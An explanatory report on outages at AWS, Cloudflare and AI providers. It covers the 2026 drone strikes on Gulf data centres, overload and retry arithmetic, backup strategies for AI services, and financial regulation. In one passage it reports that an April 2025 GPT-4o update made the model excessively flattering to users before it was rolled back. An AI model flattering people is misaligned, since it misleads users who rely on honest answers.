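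Northern Virginia accounts for 11 of the 18 major outages since 2011 for which AWS has published reports, including the four most recent. It is AWS's oldest region and a very large one, so part of the reason may be that failures there affect enough customers to need a report. A shorter outage in Tokyo on 11 November 2026 followed a similar course. Launches of new machines failed for three hours, and then new machines had connection problems for almost three more while network settings caught up. The outage mainly affected one zone, and existing machines kept running.

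The AI search engine Perplexity went down in October 2025, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, also stopped responding for many users. An AI service already running could keep answering questions if it didn't need DynamoDB, but it could not easily add machines in Northern Virginia. That problem lasted through Monday morning in the United States, when demand rises.

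### AWS in the Gulf, March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a drone hit an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The fire department cut the power while it fought the fire, which shut down one of the region's three availability zones. According to AWS's running log (2026), its file-storage service, S3, kept working normally until a second zone lost power about 17 hours later. The log shows that customers had most of a day to move out after the first strike, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls the strikes simultaneous. AWS advised customers to use the remaining UAE zones or another region, and those who chose the zone that failed next had to move again.

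AWS also reported trouble in its Bahrain region within about three minutes of the second UAE failure. It later said drones had struck two of its UAE sites directly and landed near one in Bahrain, causing structural damage and power cuts. Water from firefighting further damaged some sites. The Stack said this was apparently the first physical attack on a hyperscale cloud's data centre. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

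Systems that could survive the loss of one zone failed after the loss of two, partly because they lacked capacity. If three zones share the work equally and one fails, each of the others has to do 50% more. If a second fails, the last zone has to do three times its normal work. AWS could no longer launch new machines anywhere in the region, although those already running in the third zone kept running.

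Data storage has a similar limit. Many databases keep three copies and accept a change only when at least two confirm it. This rule prevents copies that have lost contact with each other from recording conflicting changes. The database can still accept changes after losing one copy, but not after losing two. AWS had designed S3 to withstand the complete loss of one zone, not two. The failure also disrupted the console and command-line tools that customers would have used to move their systems elsewhere.

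AWS changed some of its software so that S3 could work with the remaining equipment. By 3 March, customers could store new files and retrieve them, but they still had trouble retrieving many older files, which depended on the damaged sites. AWS at first expected repairs to take "at least a day". They have taken far longer:

- By 1 April, Bahrain systems run by the database company MongoDB had stopped working and customers could not move them elsewhere, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).
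- On 30 April, AWS said the whole Bahrain region was unavailable, after damage to a second zone, and that recovery would take several months.
- On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, as Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported. Its next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027.
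- In November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still listed both regions as open incidents.

Most customers had moved to other regions before the data losses became permanent. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that AWS has not said how many customers lost data, so the scale of the harm is uncertain.

AWS keeps the zones in a region within about 100 kilometres of each other so that data can travel between them quickly. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes about 1 millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back, and about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres and back. A database that waits for a second copy to confirm each change would become much slower if the copies were on different continents. Companies usually let a distant copy lag slightly behind instead, and accept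 that they may lose the latest changes in a disaster.

Separate cloud regions can still be close enough for one attack to hit both. Bahrain and the UAE are several hundred kilometres apart, far enough to escape the same flood or power cut, but both were within range of Iranian drones. A company that ran its service in the UAE and kept its only backup in Bahrain could have lost both. AWS recommended moving to Europe, the United States or Asia.

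### How far AI services share these weaknesses

Each failure had a different type of shared cause, so a defence against one may do nothing about another.

| Shared cause | Example | Defence | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical software updated at once | CrowdStrike | Staged release | Updates arrive later |
| Shared control plane | AWS, Northern Virginia | Independence between regions | Duplicate systems to run and test |
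| Physical closeness | AWS, UAE and Bahrain | Distance | Slower or slightly outdated copies |

AI services are exposed to all three causes. Physical closeness matters most for training, because companies put thousands of accelerators in the same place so that they can exchange results constantly. A strike on such a site would stop the training, though the company could resume from a saved copy of the model if it had enough accelerators elsewhere. Answering users' questions is easier to spread over several regions, but that also takes spare accelerators. Justin Copie, who runs the AWS partner company Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that capacity for running AI models is scarce. In a shortage, a company with a safe copy of its model on another continent may still have too few machines to run it.

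A shared control plane can stop an AI service even when its accelerators are working. AWS's own tools for AI customers are exposed to the same risk. The October 2025 failure did not reach Tokyo's machines, but the 2026 Tokyo outage affected SageMaker, AWS's service for building and running models. Regions are independent if each can start machines, check logins and find its databases without help from another. The Redshift failure shows how easily a company can overlook one remaining connection. Companies can test for such connections by deliberately cutting off a region and seeing what stops working elsewhere.

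The comparison with CrowdStrike is partly right because an AI company typically serves the same model to very many customers, so a bad update can affect all of them. Releasing updates in stages helps in both cases. If CrowdStrike had sent its rule to a random 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company could have stopped there. It has since begun to release new rules in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them.

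Recovery is different for a hosted AI model, which runs in data centres that the provider controls or rents. The provider can restore the previous version for everyone, and customers don't have to repair anything. OpenAI did this after it updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and users found the new version excessively flattering. It began restoring the old version on 28 April and finished about 24 hours later. When a hosted model fails, the customer usually gets an error message or a bad answer rather than a crashed computer, because the model doesn't run in the computer's kernel.

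Central control doesn't guarantee a quick or complete fix, however. OpenAI needed three days to begin the rollback, partly because excessive flattery is harder to detect than a crash, and a small first stage can miss such a fault. A rollback also needs working tools, and in October 2025 AWS engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could make further progress. Restoring an old model also doesn't undo what the faulty one did. If an AI agent has deleted files or sent wrong payments for thousands of customers, someone still has to find and correct the damage for each customer. Models that customers run on their own machines are closer to the CrowdStrike case, since the developer can't replace them centrally. But their owners choose when to update, so these models are less likely to fail all at once.

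## Can leading AI services fail at the same time, and would backups help?

AI services from different companies can fail at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between users and many websites, cut people off from both ChatGPT and Claude. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems within 80 minutes, though probably only Claude's and Grok's shared a cause. A backup could have helped on both days if it didn't depend on the part that failed and had enough capacity for the extra work.

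### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Websites pay Cloudflare to deliver their pages quickly and block attacks. Cloudflare receives each user's request first, checks it and passes it on. One check estimates whether the request comes from a person or a bot, using a file of "features", the traits that help tell them apart. Bots change their tactics often, so Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

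Later that day, Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file listed the columns of a table without specifying a database. Before the change, it could read only one database. Afterward it could also read a second set of underlying tables, so it listed features more than once. The program that used the file had memory for at most 200 features, far more than the usual 60 or so. The new file exceeded this limit, and the software that routes customers' traffic crashed. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, though going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple the count. As with CrowdStrike, the company had sent a data file everywhere at once, and the file crashed the programs that read it.

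Customers saw the first errors at 11:28. Cloudflare was updating the database in stages, and only the updated parts produced bad files, so for a while the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down as well, and engineers suspected an attack. They sent out an older, working file at 14:30, which restored most traffic, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Outside monitoring supports this account. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18, 2025* (2025) found that the errors came from failing servers, not broken network connections.

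Cloudflare doesn't name the AI services its outage affected. dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT, and news reports that day also named Claude. The models could have kept working, because the fault was in Cloudflare's network, which connects them to their users. But a customer who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both.

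Getting around Cloudflare was difficult too. The login page for its dashboard, where customers change their settings, relied on a Cloudflare bot test that had also failed, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't get in. After the repair, a surge of logins and retries slowed the dashboard for another 50 minutes. Customers who did route their traffic around Cloudflare lost its protection against attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) advised companies to check who had approved such emergency changes and whether staff had moved their work to unapproved services. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, according to ThousandEyes' *Internet Report Cloudflare Outage November 18, 2025*.

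### The outages of 3 September 2026

The companies' status pages and statements give this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 13:23 | Several Claude models begin to return errors |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and for developers |
| 14:43 | Some users lose access to ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 15:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 16:16 | Claude's outage ends |
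| about 17:07 | Grok's outage ends |

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 34 minutes, and ChatGPT had more errors later that day. Some users of Google's Gemini also complained, but Google had not confirmed a widespread outage when eWeek published its article, *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. The start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. OpenAI's times and Claude's recovery time come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Grok's end time is its start time plus the outage length of three hours and 37 minutes given in the eWeek article.

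SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Grok, blamed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). SpaceXAI didn't name the partners or explain the outage. Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue but didn't say whose infrastructure, and OpenAI told WIRED that a routing error had caused its outage. Neither company blamed an outside company.

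#### Did Claude and Grok fail for the same reason?

The Memphis failure probably caused Claude's errors as well as Grok's, though Anthropic has not confirmed it. SpaceXAI owns two large data centres in Memphis. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all the capacity of the smaller one, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). It also uses the larger one alongside SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Anthropic is therefore an obvious candidate for one of the unnamed partners, and Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, although its own times show Claude's errors starting seven minutes earlier. This order doesn't rule out a shared cause, because each company timed its own errors, not the failure in Memphis.

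The week after the outage, The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* described changes at SpaceX's data centres. *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese summary of that report by 杨, says that construction work accidentally affected a power line and caused the Memphis outage. It also says that SpaceX told The Information or others that the failure affected Anthropic and Google, which also rents capacity. SpaceX's public apology mentions neither company. SpaceX may have named them privately to The Information, or the summary may have merged the apology with other people's statements. Either way, the statement is weaker evidence than a confirmation from Anthropic would be.

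The reports of limited backup equipment are more convincing, because the first of them appeared before the outage. On 1 September, IT之家's *消息称SpaceX数据中心出现工程、稳定性问题，马斯克调整建设团队* (2026) summarised an earlier article in The Information, *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*. In it, four unnamed people said that some SpaceXAI sites had run for months without backup power or cooling. According to 杨, insiders also said the first two data centres opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that hyperscale clouds use, so one broken part could stop a whole cluster. SpaceX's new managers want more backup equipment and fuller testing before a site opens, even if construction takes longer.

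A satellite image from July showed 720 Tesla Megapack batteries in Memphis, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery*. If each stored 3.9 megawatt-hours, as one common model does, they could power the computers in Colossus 2 for about three hours. But SpaceX may not have connected them all by September, or may have used them mainly to smooth out swings in demand. Malik (2026) reports in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that these swings can also make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out early.

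#### Did displaced users overload ChatGPT?

Some people on X suggested that Claude and Grok users had overwhelmed ChatGPT by switching to it, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. ChatGPT did fail last, which fits this explanation. But OpenAI had restored access by 15:17, when Claude and Grok were still down and their users still had reason to switch. Extra traffic could have exposed a weakness in OpenAI's routing or contributed to the second spell of errors, but no company has published the traffic figures needed to check.

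ChatGPT's fault that day could reasonably be a coincidence. If ChatGPT has one fault of this size a week, the chance that it begins during a particular three-hour Claude outage is 3 in 168 (the number of hours in a week), or about 2%. Over 40 such outages, at least one overlap would be slightly more likely than not. The September outages are therefore evidence that Claude and Grok share a weakness, but little evidence that ChatGPT shares it too.

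### How a backup can fail under the extra load

The idea that displaced users overloaded ChatGPT is plausible because overload can spread a failure between services that share no equipment at all. The arithmetic is the same as for AWS's zones in the UAE. If three equal services each run at 70% of capacity, losing one pushes the other two to 105%, and losing two pushes the last to 210%. In general, if k of N services fail, the load on each survivor is

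Load = N × u / (N − k)

where u is the share of capacity in use beforehand. For three services to survive the loss of one, each must normally run at no more than 67%. To survive the loss of two, each must stay below about 33%.

An overload of 5% sounds manageable, but retries make it much worse. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and 105 new ones arrive. Each user, or each user's software, immediately tries again after a failure and gives up after four failed attempts. In a steady state, 5 of every 105 requests must end in giving up. If f is the chance that any one attempt fails, then

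f⁴ = 5/105, so f ≈ 0.47

Only 53% of attempts succeed, so the service receives about 188 attempts a second (100 ÷ 0.53). A 5% excess of users produces an 88% excess of traffic. Real services may do worse, because rejecting a request also takes some computing power.

Cloudflare's dashboard and the AWS recovery in October 2025 ran into this kind of backlog. Programmers can reduce it by making software wait longer after each failure, adding a random delay so programs don't all retry at once, and limiting retries. A provider can also reject less urgent work early. These measures cost little compared with new accelerators, but they don't add capacity, so at 210% the last service would still have to turn away more than half of its users.

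### Which backups are worth paying for?

The main options protect against different failures:

| Backup | Main cost | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A second model provider | Testing and maintaining two versions of an application | A shared data centre or network, or a rush of other customers |
| The same model through a second cloud | Another contract and set-up | A fault in the model, or a shortage of accelerators |
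| Spare capacity | Machines that earn less in normal times | A power or software failure that also affects the spare machines |
| A local open-weight model | Hardware, staff and often weaker answers | Tasks the model can't do, or a local power cut |

**A second model provider** is the most obvious backup for a company that uses AI, but how much it helps depends on the provider. In September 2026, Claude had an outage that lasted 173 minutes. A customer who could switch instantly to Grok would have had a working service for only seven of those minutes, because Grok failed almost at once and recovered later than Claude. With ChatGPT as the backup, the customer would have had neither service for about 34 minutes, not counting ChatGPT's second spell of errors. These are upper estimates of the downtime because many requests still got through. On the day of the Cloudflare outage, though, ChatGPT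 could have been a poor backup for Claude. Before paying for a second provider, a customer should ask which data centres and network companies it uses.

A backup also has to accept the customer's traffic. AI providers limit how many requests each account can send, and a new or rarely used account may have a low limit. A company that normally sends 1,000 requests a minute gets little help from a backup account that allows 100. The company could pay for a higher limit in advance, but if many customers switch to the backup provider at once, the higher limit only helps if the provider has reserved machines for the company.

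**Using the same model through a second cloud** avoids some of these problems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, for example, so a customer can keep the same model while changing the company that runs it. Xinhua lists Claude's website, its direct service for developers and two Anthropic applications among the products that failed in September, but not the versions sold by the clouds, which is only weak evidence that those versions kept working. Anthropic itself uses different chips and clouds, but this did not prevent the errors, which suggests that other suppliers aren't enough unless they have free machines and software can move work to them quickly.

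Clouds can also share a power grid. In July 2026, lights flickered from Washington to Chicago after a data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that serves 67 million people in 13 states, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. PJM covers AWS's Northern Virginia and Ohio regions, as well as Microsoft and Google data centres in Virginia. Most data centres have generators, so a grid failure won't necessarily stop them, but a backup on another grid gives customers more independence.

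**Spare capacity** is the only remedy that directly prevents overload, and it is expensive. Three equal sites that can survive the loss of one need 1.5 times the capacity their work requires. Six equal sites need only 1.2 times, because each failure removes a smaller share. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, so leaving a third of it idle would tie up about $12 billion. An AI company can reduce this waste by using the spare machines for training or research and pausing that work in an emergency. The main drawback is then delayed research, though the company also needs enough time to load its models onto the machines.

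Rented capacity may not stay available for long. Musk has said that Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 runs for 180 days and that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. He said SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce. A company that relies on such a site as a backup could therefore lose it during a shortage, when a backup would be most useful.

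**A local open-weight model**, whose files anyone can download and run, is the most independent backup. If a company already has one running in its own building, an outage at Cloudflare, Memphis or a model provider doesn't affect the model. A small model on one or two accelerators can sort messages or summarise documents, while harder work waits until the main service returns. Running a large one for thousands of employees is much more expensive, and the hardware may sit idle most of the year. This backup is most useful where even a simple service is much better than none, as in a hospital that needs to find information in patients' notes.

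#### Switching models can introduce new errors

The main objection to changing models in an emergency is that two models can respond differently to the same instructions. One may refuse a request that the other accepts, or return a date in another format and break the program that uses it. Even two versions of one model can differ this much. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. Software that ran those answers directly would have failed, even if the code itself was no worse.

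Those models are old, and newer ones follow formatting instructions more reliably. The study still shows why a company has to test its whole application with the backup and not just compare the models' general abilities. It also has to retest whenever either model changes. For some work, a wrong answer from a poorly tested backup is worse than no answer. A bank might let an untested model draft internal notes but stop automated payments until the main model is working again.

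A company can test its backup by sending it a small share of real work every day, perhaps 5%. Staff then notice differences between the two services while the main one is still available, and the backup account has a record of regular use. This costs more than an unused account, but it gives much better evidence that the switch will work. For most companies, it is a sensible first step for urgent tasks, while tasks that can wait three hours may need no backup.

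### What financial regulators require

Banks and insurers can't always decide for themselves how much backup to have. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and test their systems. They also need an exit plan for each supplier that supports a critical function. These duties cover AI services even if regulators don't supervise the provider. But even a good plan for leaving a supplier over several months may not let a bank switch during a three-hour outage.

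DORA also lets the EU's financial authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. To choose them, the authorities consider how many financial firms depend on a supplier, what the firms use it for and how easily they could replace it. The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. It includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and the data-centre operator Equinix, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI or Cloudflare. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but they are on the list because of the technology services they sell to financial firms.

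The authorities can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information or refuses an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. The authorities can't order a supplier to build more backup capacity, but national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using that supplier.

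The UK's rules for "critical third parties" took effect on 1 January 2025. They apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, which must map what their services depend on, test whether they could withstand severe disruption, and report serious incidents. By January 2026, the Treasury had designated none. That month, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and called on the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers.

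There is a case for leaving AI developers off these lists while banks can choose among a dozen of them, but it is weaker if a bank needs weeks to test a replacement or if the replacement runs in the same data centre. Supervising cloud providers helps only partly. A bank that buys Claude through AWS is dealing with a supplier on the EU list, but a bank that buys it directly from Anthropic is not, even if the model runs on the same AWS machines.
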